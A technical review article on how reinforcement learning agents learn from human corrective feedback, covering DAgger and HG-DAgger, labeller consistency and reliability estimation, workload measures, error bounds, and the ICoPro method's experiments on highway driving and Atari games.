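# Human corrective feedback for reinforcement learning agents: workload, consistency and transfer beyond games

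## What corrective feedback is and how an agent learns from it

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a game or a simulated road, receives a numerical score for what happens, and adjusts its behaviour to score higher. This method has produced very strong game players and capable robot controllers. However, it needs a score that matches what people want, which is hard to write down for most tasks, and the agent often fails a great many times before it makes progress. To help with both problems, corrective feedback adds a person, or labeller, who watches the agent and, when it chooses badly, supplies the action it should have chosen.

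How well an agent learns from corrective feedback depends a good deal on the person giving it. Labellers get tired, disagree with one another and change their minds, and the way a system collects their corrections can reduce or worsen these problems.

### The learning loop on a five-lane road

In *Reinforcement Learning from Imperfect Corrective Actions and Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained agents in a simple driving simulator. The agent controls one car among 40 others on a straight five-lane road. At each step it receives 35 numbers giving the positions, speeds and headings of its own car and the nearest vehicles. It then picks one of five actions: move a lane left, move a lane right, speed up, slow down or carry on. The simulator moves all the cars, then returns a reward (the score for that step) and the next set of numbers. A drive ends after 50 steps, or earlier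 if the agent crashes.

The agent's rule for choosing an action in each situation is its policy. One common way to build a policy is to estimate, for every situation $s$ and action $a$, the total future reward that follows. This estimate is the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward $t$ steps later, $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over possible outcomes, and $\gamma$ is a discount slightly below one (0.99 in this study) that makes distant rewards count a little less. The policy is to take the action with the highest Q-value.

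Suppose the reward is −1 for a crash and 0 for everything else, which is one of the versions Jiang and colleagues tried. The car is closing on a slow vehicle. If speeding up is certain to cause a crash three steps later, its Q-value is −0.99³, or about −0.97. If slowing down leads to a safe drive, its Q-value is 0, so the car brakes. But a car that drives at the minimum speed for all 50 steps also scores 0, the highest possible score, even though the designers wanted a car that drives fast and overtakes. A reward that only roughly expresses what the designer wants is called a proxy reward. In other versions, the designers added points for speed and lane changes, but then they had to guess how much weight to give speed relative to a crash.

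A correction gives the agent the action the labeller would have chosen, so the agent doesn't have to guess it. In one of the study's examples, the agent chose to slow down, and a labeller who could see how the other cars were moving marked "faster" instead.

### Corrections, demonstrations, ratings and preferences

People can teach an agent in several other ways, and the term "human feedback" in studies often refers to one of those. In a demonstration, the person does the whole task while a program records it. The recording shows good driving only in the situations that a good driver gets into. The person also has to be able to do the whole task.

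Evaluative feedback is a rating of what the agent did. If a driving agent has five actions and a labeller presses "bad" when the car slows down, the rating discourages that action, but the agent still has to find out which of the other four is better. An early system, TAMER (2008), trained a model to predict a person's numerical ratings and had the agent choose the action with the highest predicted rating. According to the survey *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), evaluative feedback is attractive because the labeller needs to be able to judge the task but not perform it.

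With preferences, the labeller sees two clips and picks the better one. If each clip lasts ten steps, one answer covers 20 of the agent's decisions without showing which of them mattered, so the usual method collects many answers, fits a reward function to them and uses it to train the agent. Preferences can also be useful where corrections would struggle. In one project described in the survey, people chose the more human-like of two robot hand movements. Most people can recognise human-like movement, but few could produce it by steering a robot hand with many joints.

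A correction names a better action for one situation, so it gives more direct information about the policy than a rating does. It also requires more of the labeller, who must know what the agent should have done. Jiang and colleagues argue that corrections still require less than demonstrations, since people who could not complete a task themselves can often say what to do at a given moment. That is plausible, but their user study measured what the agents learned, not how hard the labellers found the work.

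The terminology for corrective feedback is unsettled. *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Retzlaff, Das and colleagues, 2024) lists evaluative feedback, action advice, action preferences and demonstrations as the ways people take part in an agent's learning, with no separate entry for corrections. The closest is action advice, which suggests what to do in a given situation. A person can also block dangerous actions, but they have to watch every frame, and blocking an action doesn't tell the agent what to do instead.

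Not every correction specifies an exact action. *From Action Labels to Sets* (2025) distinguishes absolute corrections, which replace the agent's action, from relative ones, which give a direction but not a size, such as "further left". Many algorithms handle relative corrections by assuming a target action a fixed distance away in that direction. The method in that paper instead treats the correction as defining a set of acceptable actions. In robotics, the labeller may correct an arm's motion by pushing it by hand, and *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback* (2025) notes that methods that learn from such corrections assume the corrected motion is better than the original.

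A person's correction is often no better than the action it replaces. In *Q-OIL* (2026), eight people familiar with remote robot control took over from simulated robots during training. The person's action was better than the robot's own in 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, as judged by reference Q-values for each task.

### From copying to taking over

The simplest way to learn from a person's actions is behaviour cloning. A labeller performs the task, a program records each situation and the action the labeller took, and supervised learning fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation, without using a reward. But the agent makes small errors, which lead it into situations the labeller never encountered, where it has no examples to copy and makes larger errors.

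Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, showed this with a kart-racing game on a track that floats in space, so a bad steering decision sends the kart over the edge. Training behaviour cloning on more laps of a person's driving did not reduce the falls. The laps were nearly all alike, and a person who stays on the track never demonstrates how to get back from its edge.

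Their remedy was DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. The labeller performs the task, and the program trains a first policy on the recording, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The agent performs the task with that policy and gets into its own kinds of trouble.
3. The labeller supplies the right action for every situation the agent visited.
4. The program adds these pairs to everything collected so far and trains a new policy on the whole collection.
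5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the program keeps whichever policy does best in testing.

In a variant, either the labeller or the agent is chosen at random to control the car at each step, and the labeller is chosen less often each round. In both versions, DAgger stores the labeller's action for every step, whoever is driving. In the kart game, with a human labeller and one lap of about 1,000 labels per round, the agent almost never fell off the track after five rounds and never did after fifteen. Ross and colleagues also proved that, under suitable assumptions, mistakes grow far more slowly with task length than they can under behaviour cloning.

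Labelling takes a lot of work, though. Twenty rounds of kart racing involve about 20,000 steering decisions. For their other game, *Super Mario Bros.*, Ross and colleagues collected 5,000 labels per round from a planning program with access to the game's internal state. Such a program is a scripted labeller, which stands in for a person and gives feedback by a fixed rule. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* observes that DAgger's labeller has usually been an algorithm because labelling is so much work.

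A second difficulty is that people steer by feeling how the vehicle responds, as Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) pointed out in *HG-DAgger*. Under plain DAgger, the labeller turns a wheel that does nothing. Under the coin-toss variant, the wheel works only some of the time, which feels like a lag and tends to make drivers overcorrect. The recorded actions then differ from what the same person would do in a car that responded normally.

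Human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, lets the labeller take full control at any time. The agent drives until the labeller judges the situation unsafe. The labeller then takes over, brings the car back to safety without interruption, and hands control back. In the test car, the labeller took control by turning the wheel and returned it by pressing a button. The program stores only the steps when the labeller was driving and adds them to the data for the next round of training. It also logs the agent's uncertainty at each takeover, which is later used to identify risky situations.

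Kelly and colleagues compared the three methods on a two-lane road with stationary cars to weave between. All three started from a policy cloned from 10,000 labelled steps, then received up to 2,000 more labels in each of five rounds. In simulation, the HG-DAgger agent left the road and hit cars less often than the others for a given number of labels. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds, when the agent was in control more of the time. The researchers suspected that the perceived lag was the cause but did not test this. With a real car and simulated obstacles, behaviour cloning produced six road departures and one collision, DAgger one of each, and HG-DAgger none. Kelly and colleagues warn that so few runs prove little. In HG-DAgger's last round, the labeller gave fewer than 2,000 labels because the agent needed less intervention.

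The methods differ most clearly in which data they keep. The table compares them on a hypothetical 50-step drive in which a labeller who could take over would do so for six steps. The last row is Intervention Weighted Regression, a later method that the survey describes as an answer to a flaw in HG-DAgger: an agent trained only on the labeller's interventions learns how to recover from dangerous situations but not how to avoid them.

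| Method | Who drives | What the program stores |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Labeller, 50 steps | 50 of the labeller's own situations and actions |
| DAgger, after the first round | Agent, 50 steps | 50 of the agent's situations, each with the labeller's action |
| HG-DAgger | Agent 44 steps, labeller 6 | The labeller's 6 steps |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | Agent 44 steps, labeller 6 | The labeller's 6 steps in one store, the agent's 44 in another |

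During training, Intervention Weighted Regression draws equally from its two stores, so in this example each step of the takeover would count about seven times as much as a step of the agent's own driving.

All of these methods imitate, and an agent that only imitates cannot discover that its labeller was wrong. Reinforcement learning can use corrections as well as a reward. Jiang and colleagues do this by adjusting Q-values. When a labeller has marked "faster" for some situation, training raises the Q-value of "faster" and lowers those of the other actions until "faster" leads each of them by a fixed margin of 0.05. Ordinary reinforcement learning on the proxy reward then spreads the change to the situations that lead up to this one, and may weaken a correction that turns out badly. Reinforcement learning can also use takeovers. *UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes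 HIL-SERL, a system for robot arms that puts the person's steps into two stores, one that began with demonstrations and one that holds all experience, and trains on a mixture of both.

### How the correction reaches the agent

In HG-DAgger, the labeller corrects the agent live, and the correction takes effect at once. This can prevent a crash, and the labeller sees whether the correction worked. Live correction also requires quick reactions, and Kelly and colleagues say their method does not suit tasks in which people cannot spot danger in time. The alternative is to mark corrections on a recording. Jiang and colleagues showed labellers clips, which were ten steps long in the highway task, and let them pick a step and mark a better action, or pass the clip if nothing was wrong. The labeller can see a crash coming and go back to the decision that caused it. But the car never carries out the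 marked action, so nobody learns at the time whether it would have helped.

In a human-gated system, the labeller also decides when to make a correction. In a robot-gated system, a rule in the agent's software calls for help, and until then the labeller can, in principle, do something else. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, object that human-gated methods require a person to watch the entire training run. The difficulty with robot-gated methods is choosing the rule. A common approach is to train several copies of the policy and call for help when they disagree by more than a set amount. Cai and colleagues plotted this disagreement against a person's actual takeovers in a driving simulator. It did not trigger a call for help when a car in front suddenly swerved, but it did on a curve the agent was handling well.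 Their own rule learns from an initial human-gated period and predicts a takeover where the agent's action differs from what the person did.

Corrections also vary in length. A labeller can mark one action on a clip, which corrects a single decision, or take over and control the agent for a stretch of time. A takeover shows a whole recovery, including what to do after the first move, but it mixes the important step with many routine ones, and the record does not distinguish them.

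### Measuring workload and agreement

Researchers measure workload, the human effort that feedback costs, in several ways that do not convert into one another.

Time per label is the labeller's working time divided by the number of corrections. It depends on the quality of the agent. A labeller who watches a clip and finds nothing wrong has spent time without producing a label, so each correction appears to take longer as the agent improves.

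The label budget is the number of corrections a training run may use. Jiang and colleagues allowed 1,500 corrections in 150,000 steps (1%) for the highway task, and between 500 and 16,000 for Atari video games. Those runs used scripted labellers; the human labellers in the same study gave fewer than 500 corrections. The budget doesn't include clips that a labeller watched and chose not to correct. It also depends on what counts as one label. Kelly and colleagues counted every time step of steering, so a few seconds of steering produced many labels, whereas each correction in Jiang and colleagues' study was a separate decision about what to fix and how. We can therefore learn very little about who worked harder by comparing 20,000 labels of the first kind with 1,500 of the second.

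Studies with takeovers usually report how much of the training the person controlled, ideally as a share of steps. Lin and colleagues give an average human intervention rate of 54.03% for HIL-SERL over five robot tasks, from about 39% for moving a ring to about 77% for folding a towel. This rate excludes time spent watching. They say systems like this need a skilled operator to monitor training continuously, so the operator was presumably watching during the other 46% too. Their own system lowers the rate to 0.77%, but it keeps human takeover as a safety backstop, so someone still has to be there. A count of takeovers is a weaker measure still, since one takeover may last a second or a minute.

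Consistency is how far feedback on the same behaviour agrees between labellers, or for one labeller on different days. Mathematical models usually represent it as the probability that a label is right. The simplest measure is the percentage of cases in which two labellers agree, but this overstates consistency when most cases are easy. Suppose two people each correct 10% of a car's steps and leave 90% alone. If they chose the steps at random, they would still agree on 82% of them (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, accounts for this by dividing the agreement above chance by the maximum possible agreement above chance. An observed agreement of 85% then gives (0.85 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement.

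Neither number shows that the labellers were right, because two people can share a mistake. Disagreement does not necessarily mean that one of them is wrong, since one labeller might overtake on the left and another on the right, and both may be good drivers. Both might still rate the agent's braking as bad, which would hide this difference, so a consistency figure for ratings does not apply to corrections of the same behaviour.

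Researchers usually measure perceived effort with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. After a session, the person marks six scales from 0 to 100: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand (how rushed the work felt), performance, effort and frustration. Higher marks mean a heavier load, so the performance scale runs from success at 0 to failure at 100. In the full version, the person also compares all 15 pairs of scales and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the load. A scale's weight is the number of times it was picked, and the total score is the weighted average of the marks. A scale picked in all five of its comparisons therefore gets a third of the total weight. Many researchers skip the comparisons and use the plain average, which they call the raw index.

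The questionnaire can measure the strain of watching, which a takeover count leaves out. But its scores depend on memory and on how each person uses the scale, so they are safer for comparing two systems that the same people have tried than for comparing studies. Each session gets only one score, so the questionnaire cannot identify which corrections were hard. The score also does not increase with the length of the session, so a labeller may give the same marks after ten minutes as after three hours.

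## What calculation says about errors and unreliable labels

The proof that explains DAgger's advantage over behaviour cloning assumes that the labeller always gives the right action. Other calculations allow for labellers who are sometimes wrong, and show that the number of labels needed rises steeply as accuracy falls.

### How mistakes add up over a drive

Suppose a behaviour-cloned car picks the wrong action in 1% of the situations that come up when its labeller drives. At that rate it would average half a mistake per 50-step drive, but the rate no longer holds once an error takes the car somewhere the labeller never went.

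Ross and colleagues give the resulting bound for a task of $T$ steps and an error rate of $\varepsilon$. The chance of at least one error in a drive is at most $T\varepsilon$, and a drive with an error has at most $T$ bad steps. Copying therefore adds at most $T \times T\varepsilon = T^2\varepsilon$ bad steps to the labeller's own total. With $T = 50$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the bound is 25, but even a car that errs on every step after its first error would average only about 11 bad steps. In some tasks, though, the number of bad steps does grow with the square of $T$, so doubling the length of the drive roughly quadruples it.

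The bound for DAgger comes from a different argument, in which the agent drives the first part of the road and the labeller drives the rest. Moving the handover one step later increases the total cost only if the agent errs at that step, and then by at most $u$, the largest increase one wrong action can cause when the labeller drives from there on. Moving the handover from the start of the drive to the end takes $T$ such moves, so the total extra cost is at most $uT\varepsilon$, which is 0.5 times $u$ in the example.

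The bound then depends on $u$. If the worst mistake is a clumsy lane change that loses five steps, the bound is 2.5. If it is a crash that ruins the whole drive, $u$ is close to 50 and the bound is back to about 25. DAgger's guarantee is weakest for mistakes that even a good driver can't undo.

The two bounds also use different error rates. For copying, $\varepsilon$ is the rate in the labeller's situations, while for DAgger it is the rate in the situations the agent gets into, which may be harder to keep at 1%. DAgger guarantees only that one of its policies will do nearly as well as the best single policy could have done on all the situations met in training. If the agent's network is too simple to learn both ordinary driving and recovery, even the best policy may not be very good. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that the bound does not guarantee performance with a finite amount of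 data.

The bound's most important assumption is that the labeller labels every situation the agent visits and always knows the right answer. The bound compares the agent only with the labeller, so if the labeller brakes when they should overtake, an agent that learns to brake has made no error by this measure.

### When asking is worth the cost

More recent theory has narrowed the gap between copying and asking. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) analysed copying with the log loss, a common training objective that penalises a policy for giving a low probability to the labeller's action. The older argument multiplies the error rate per step by $T$ to get the chance of any error in a drive, whereas Foster and colleagues bounded that chance directly from whole recorded drives. When the agent uses the same network at every step, as almost all agents do, the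 bound on its total error then grows with $T$ instead of $T^2$. They also proved that, without further assumptions, no method that queries the labeller can guarantee an improvement on this, even when mistakes are easy to recover from.

That result assumes that the agent's network can represent the labeller's policy exactly, and that the labeller always does the same thing in the same situation. If the labeller varies, learning can be slower. Halving the agent's shortfall can take four times as many drives, compared with twice as many for a consistent labeller. The slowdown depends on how much the varied choices differ in value. A labeller who sometimes overtakes on the left and sometimes on the right, with equally good results, causes no slowdown.

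Foster and colleagues counted whole drives. In *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning*, Li and Zhang (2024) counted labelled situations, which is a closer measure of the labeller's time. In their version of DAgger, the agent drives and the program picks one situation from the drive at random for the labeller to answer. This has a better guarantee than copying if an answer takes much less effort than $R/u$ steps of demonstration, where $R$ is the most a whole drive can score and $u$ is the most one mistake can lose. If a drive can score 50 points and the worst mistake loses five, an answer would have to take well under the effort of ten demonstration steps. In simulated movement tasks, with trained programs as labellers, the method matched or beat copying on several tasks with half as many labels.

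None of this work has measured that effort ratio with people. Li and Zhang also leave takeovers to future work, but they note that a short stretch of corrective driving may take less effort than labelling each of its steps separately, which would favour takeovers.

An agent can also save labels by asking less often. *Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (2023) describes an agent that decides at each point whether to query a labeller who makes mistakes. Its bound on the number of queries depends on how often the best policy meets situations where the choice between actions is close. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), the rate at which the agent asks a mentor for help eventually falls to zero. The guarantee is only that the agent ends up nearly as good as the mentor, who may be mediocre. Both analyses count questions but not the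 time a person spends waiting for them.

### When the labeller slips

Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) dropped the assumption of a perfect labeller in *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*. In their model, the labeller follows a good policy with probability $1-\eta$ at each step and otherwise draws an action from a noise distribution. The agent must match the good policy without copying the random actions.

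When the labeller makes mistakes, asking for labels while the agent drives has a very large advantage over learning only from recordings of the labeller driving. If the labeller errs on 20% of steps, only about one in 70,000 recorded 50-step drives is free of errors ($0.8^{50}$). An agent that learns only from recordings may almost never see the later part of a correct drive, and in the worst case the number of recordings it needs grows exponentially with the length of the task. When the agent drives and the labeller only labels, an error spoils one label but doesn't change what the car does on that drive, and 20% noise raises the bound on the number of rounds by a factor of $1/0.8^2$, or about 1.6.

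This is an argument for marking corrections on the agent's own drives, and a weaker one for takeovers, because a slip during a takeover moves the car. The paper's tests used language models as both labeller and agent. On an addition task with 20% noise, the new method reached perfect accuracy, but copying failed, and so did standard methods of learning from feedback on the student's own answers. Labelling the student's own answers was therefore not enough. The versions that worked also had the student always act on its best guess during training, instead of sampling from several possibilities.

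Those calculations assume that the agent knows how often the labeller slips and in what way. If it doesn't, extra labels may not help at all. Suppose slips affect at most a share $\alpha$ of the labels, and at most a share $\rho$ of the slips land on any one action. Sriraman and colleagues' guarantee then requires $\alpha(1+\rho) < 1$, which means the right action has to turn up more often than the most common wrong one. A labeller who keeps making the same mistake is therefore much harder to learn from than one who slips at random. If every slip is a random pick from five actions, slips can make up as much as 83% of the labels, but if they all land on the same wrong action, they must stay below half.

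### How much one label is worth

The agent's side of the problem is to decide how far to trust the labels it has. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, worked this out for evaluative feedback in the form of "right" and "wrong" labels. Their model gives each label the same probability $C$ of being right, which they call its consistency. If $\Delta$ is the number of "right" labels for an action minus the number of "wrong" ones, and the action was as likely to be good as bad beforehand, then

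$$P(\text{good}) = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

Each time the lead grows by one label, the odds are multiplied by $C/(1-C)$. With $C = 0.8$ the multiplier is 4, so a lead of two gives odds of 16 to 1, or a probability of 0.94. With $C = 0.6$ the multiplier is only 1.5, and even a lead of six gives about 11 to 1, or 0.92.

Building a lead of six takes more than six labels, because some labels are wrong. For a good action, each label adds an average of $C-(1-C) = 2C-1$ to the lead, so reaching a lead of $\Delta$ takes $\Delta/(2C-1)$ labels on average. The first labeller needs an average of 2/0.6, or between three and four labels, and the second needs 6/0.2, or 30.

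| Consistency $C$ | Lead $\Delta$ | Probability the action is good | Average number of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2 | 0.94 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 3 | 0.93 | 7.5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 0.92 | 30 |
| 0.55 | 12 | 0.92 | 120 |

A tired labeller whose accuracy drops from 80% to 60% needs to give about nine times as many labels to support the same decision. At 50% accuracy, the labels carry no information, however many there are.

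Griffith and colleagues combine the labels with what the agent has learned from reward by multiplying the two sets of probabilities. If the agent's own experience favours speeding up over braking by 70% to 30%, and the labels favour braking by 94% to 6%, the combined probability of braking is 87%.

The agent also needs a value for $C$, and a wrong value can harm its learning. If a labeller is right 80% of the time and an action has two more "right" labels than "wrong" ones, the probability that the action is right is 0.94. An agent that assumes the labeller is right only 55% of the time will put that probability at 0.60. In the simulated games, that underestimate removed nearly all the benefit of the feedback. An agent that sets $C$ to 1 will permanently rule out an action after a single "wrong" label. This sped up learning in the two small games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimating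 $C$ can leave the agent with a poor policy, especially when feedback is rare.

The same reasoning gives a correction more weight than a rating. Suppose exactly one of five actions is right and all five are equally likely at the start. If a labeller who is right 80% of the time says that slowing down was wrong, the probability that each of the other four actions is right rises from 20% to about 24%. If the labeller instead corrects the action to "faster", is right 80% of the time and spreads any mistakes evenly, the probability for "faster" rises to 80%. Corrections are harder to give, so they may well be less accurate. But even if the labeller's corrections were right only 40% of the time, the probability for the named action would rise to 40%, compared with about 24% for each remaining action after the rating.

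### Estimating who is reliable

In practice $C$ is unknown, and there may be several labellers of different quality. *Reinforcement Learning with Feedback from Multiple Humans with Diverse Skills* (Yamagata, McConville and Santos-Rodríguez, 2021) extended Griffith and colleagues' method to estimate each labeller's consistency during training. The extended method still uses "right" and "wrong" ratings.

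The method goes back and forth between two unknowns: whether an action is the best one, and how reliable the labeller is. It starts with $C = 0.5$ and works out the probability that the action is best, using the labels and the agent's own experience of reward. It then sets $C$ to the share of labels that were probably right, and repeats. Suppose a labeller has called an action "right" eight times and "wrong" twice. If the agent now thinks there is a 90% chance that the action is best, the new estimate is

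$$C = \frac{0.9 \times 8 + 0.1 \times 2}{10} = 0.74$$

If the agent had estimated that chance at 10% from its experience, the same labels would have given an estimate of 0.26. The program averages these estimates over the situations the agent meets, giving more weight to situations with many labels and large Q-values.

The method pools labellers by multiplying their evidence. Suppose three labellers with consistencies of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 rate an action "right", "wrong" and "wrong". A majority vote would reject the action. With this method, the first rating multiplies the odds that the action is good by 9, and the second divides them by 1.5. The third labeller is wrong four times out of five, so their "wrong" counts in the action's favour and multiplies the odds by 4. The result is odds of 24 to 1 that the action is good. Once the agent has learned how consistent each labeller is, someone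 who is wrong four times out of five is as useful as someone who is right that often.

Yamagata and colleagues tested this in Pac-Man on a five-by-five grid, with eight simulated labellers. A program that had already learned the game supplied the right answers, and the labellers reported them with consistencies spread evenly from 0.2 to 0.9. Each rated about 20% of the agent's actions. Their average consistency was 0.55, so trusting them all equally would have been little better than guessing at random. Averaged over 200 training runs of 2,000 games each, the agent's estimates of the labellers' consistencies settled at the true values. This agent learned faster than one without feedback or one that assumed a consistency of 0.8 for every labeller. With a single labeller, a consistency of 0.2 helped about as much as 0.8, but wrongly assuming 0.8 did severe harm.

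The agent's own reward makes this possible. From one labeller's ratings alone, the agent could not tell a good labeller from one who reversed every answer. But the method then measures labellers against the reward. If the reward is a poor proxy, a labeller who keeps marking down behaviour that the reward wrongly encourages will look unreliable, and the agent may reverse the feedback it most needs. Yamagata and colleagues see a use for this, since a low estimate can prompt whoever runs the training to check the reward function as well as the labeller, but it helps only if someone does check.

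The method also keeps a separate count for every situation and action, which is impossible when a car's position and speed can take any value. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz replaced the counts with a neural network that predicts whether an action is right. In simulation, this version on average matched or beat the methods they compared it with.

### Where the assumptions break

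A single $C$ for each labeller hides differences in their accuracy between situations. A labeller might be right 95% of the time in ordinary traffic but only 40% of the time at merges, where a tenth of the labels fall. Their average would be about 0.9. Using that average, the agent would take two "right" labels for an action at a merge to mean the action is almost 99% likely to be right, when the true probability is about 31%. More labels from the same person would increase both the agent's confidence and its error. Yamagata and colleagues suggest estimating consistency separately for groups of situations.

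Some evidence from another field suggests that this kind of separation helps. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation with twelve labellers, two of them adversarial, in which each item got three labels. When the labellers' error rates depended on the true category, a majority vote was right 79.4% of the time, and weighting each vote by the labeller's overall reliability did no better. Dawid and Skene's 1979 method, which estimates a separate error rate for each category, reached 88.1%. Products are easier to divide into categories than driving is, so an agent might gain less. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (2025) derives conditions under which a simple majority vote is still the best rule for two-way choices, mainly for labellers who all have the same error rates and are not adversarial. The conditions may fail even among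 such labellers, so they have to be checked for each set of labels.

Takeovers also vary in their timing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, model the decision to take over as random and dependent on what has happened so far, because even the same operator picks different moments when marking the same video again. Their agent learns a range of possible outcomes for each action, whereas most methods learn only the average. During training, it prefers actions whose bad outcomes are less bad. This allows for inconsistent timing without estimating how inconsistent any one person is.

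The assumption that each situation has one right action can also make the agent misjudge people. Suppose overtaking on the left and on the right are equally good, and two competent drivers each approve of one side and reject the other. In Yamagata and colleagues' scheme, if the agent's own experience slightly favours the left, that is enough to push the estimate for the driver who prefers the left towards 1 and the estimate for the other towards 0. The agent would then reverse the second driver's ratings. Averaging over many other situations reduces this effect, but the more a task depends on personal preference, the more the estimates will reflect agreement with the agent instead of skill.

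The most serious problem is mistakes that labellers share. If nine labellers are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 98% of the time. But if they all watch through a camera with the same blind spot, and so are all right or wrong together, the vote is right only 80% of the time, the same as a single labeller. Multiplying their evidence is worse, because it treats each repeated judgement as new evidence. When five such labellers agree, it gives odds of 1,024 to 1 that they are right, when the real odds are 4 to 1.

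Partial overlap does much of the same damage. Arbuzov (2026), in *Decision System Engineering*, gives a formula for judges whose biases have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another. In removing bias, $k$ of them do the work of

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent judges. Twelve people with similar training and a correlation of 0.9 are worth 1.1. Their random errors still average out, so the panel's scores look steadier while remaining almost as biased as one member's. With a correlation of only 0.1, no panel of any size is worth more than ten independent voters, as *Odds Law* (2026) points out in a similar analysis of voting. There is a measured case with AI judges in place of people: the nine in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) were worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong together on about 5% of the questions, where independent errors would have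 produced almost no such cases.

Agreement among labellers cannot show whether they are accurate or share a bias. The label-checking method in *JABER* (2026) therefore keeps both explanations open as new judgments come in. Collecting more labels doesn't reliably help either. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that a model trained on people's preference choices will learn a consistent shift in those choices. The agent's own reward gives Yamagata and colleagues' method some protection, because it penalises an action that causes a crash however many people approved of it. The reward doesn't help with tailgating or needless braking if it never penalises them.

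## Experiments with scripted labellers, and a small check with people

Jiang and colleagues based their method, ICoPro, on the idea that a reward and a labeller tend to be wrong in different situations, so an agent that learns from both can avoid some of the errors of each. Testing this takes many training runs, and most of theirs used scripted labellers, which can supply thousands of corrections at a chosen accuracy. They also ran a small trial with people.

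### How ICoPro learns from a correction

Training runs for 100 to 400 rounds, depending on the task, and each round has three phases. In the first, the agent acts for 5,000 steps in most of the Atari games and 1,000 in highway driving, and the program picks short clips from the recording at random. The labeller may correct one action in each clip.

In the second phase, the agent trains only on the corrections, including those from earlier rounds, until its preferred action matches 98% of them. This training minimises a quantity called the margin loss. For a situation $s$ in which the labeller chose action $a_L$, the loss is

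$$\max_a\left[Q(s,a) + l(a_L,a)\right] - Q(s,a_L)$$

where $l$ is 0 for the labeller's action and 0.05, the margin, for every other action. Suppose three actions have Q-values of 1.00, 0.98 and 0.90, and the labeller chose the second. Adding the margin to the other two gives 1.05, 0.98 and 0.95. The highest of these is 1.05, so the loss is 1.05 − 0.98 = 0.07. Training then lowers the first Q-value and raises the second. Once they stand at, say, 0.99 and 1.04, the loss is zero and the correction stops pushing. The third action plays no part, because only the strongest rival counts.

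A small margin gives the labeller's action the highest Q-value but keeps that value close to the others, so rewards the agent receives later can still change the order.

The agent uses that experience in the third phase, when it trains on its recorded play with two standard reinforcement learning losses. One compares each Q-value with the reward received plus the best Q-value one step later. The other spans more steps, 20 in most tasks, so the effect of a correction reaches earlier decisions faster. If a correction has raised the value of a situation, a single update can pass some of that rise to a decision made 20 steps earlier. Jiang and colleagues concede that the longer version has no firm theoretical basis here and use it because it helps.

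The margin loss stays on during this phase. The recording contains only the actions the agent took, so it doesn't show where the labeller's action would have led, and without the margin loss the agent could forget the correction. The agent learns the result of the marked action in later rounds, when it tries that action and receives whatever reward follows.

The program also generates pseudo-labels. For each recorded step without a correction, it takes the action preferred by an older copy of the agent's network and treats it as if a labeller had marked it. If the older copy gives "left" a Q-value of 0.70 and "right" 0.69, training pushes for a gap of 0.05 in favour of "left". Pseudo-labels require no human effort and keep the policy from changing abruptly, but they add no information about what the labeller prefers. Many will be wrong early in training, though Jiang and colleagues expect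 their quality to rise as the agent improves. The loss gives the real labels as a group the same weight as the pseudo-labels as a group. Since the real labels cover at most 1% of steps, each counts for far more than a pseudo-label.

### The scripted labeller and its budget

Each scripted labeller in the study was a trained agent. Jiang and colleagues trained it on reward with Rainbow, a standard method for learning Q-values, though not necessarily until it played as well as it could. To label a clip, the labeller compares two of its Q-values at each step, one for the action it would have taken and one for the action the agent in the clip took. It corrects the step with the largest gap. If a clip has gaps of 0.01, 0.30 and 0.05, it corrects the second step.

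The script marks one action in every clip, so there are as many labels as clips. Each Atari game had a smaller and a larger label budget, and none exceeded 0.8% of the agent's steps. The budget for highway driving was 1%.

Those percentages don't include the time needed to watch the clips. Each Atari step lasts four frames of a game that runs at 60 frames per second, so a 25-step clip shows about 1.7 seconds of play. The 500 clips of the smaller Boxing budget therefore come to 14 minutes of footage. The 16,000 clips for the action game Hero come to more than seven hours and contain 20% of what the agent did in training. The highway car makes one decision per second, so its 1,500 ten-step clips add up to just over four hours. A script can process all of these clips in moments, but a person would have to watch them and also stop, go back and choose an action.

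### How the agents scored

The table gives average scores for the seven harder Atari games. Jiang and colleagues call the "Corrections only" method HG-DAgger, although in their version nobody takes control from the agent. The method is ICoPro without the third phase, so the agent imitates the marked corrections and never learns from reward.

| Game (label budgets) | Scripted labeller | Reward only | Corrections only, larger budget | ICoPro, smaller budget | ICoPro, larger budget |
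|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boxing (500 / 2,000) | 66.1 | 2.0 | 25.0 | 61.4 | 61.5 |
| Seaquest (2,000 / 8,000) | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,167 | 1,275 |
| Battlezone (2,000 / 8,000) | 24,485 | 17,058 | 16,573 | 19,969 | 20,030 |
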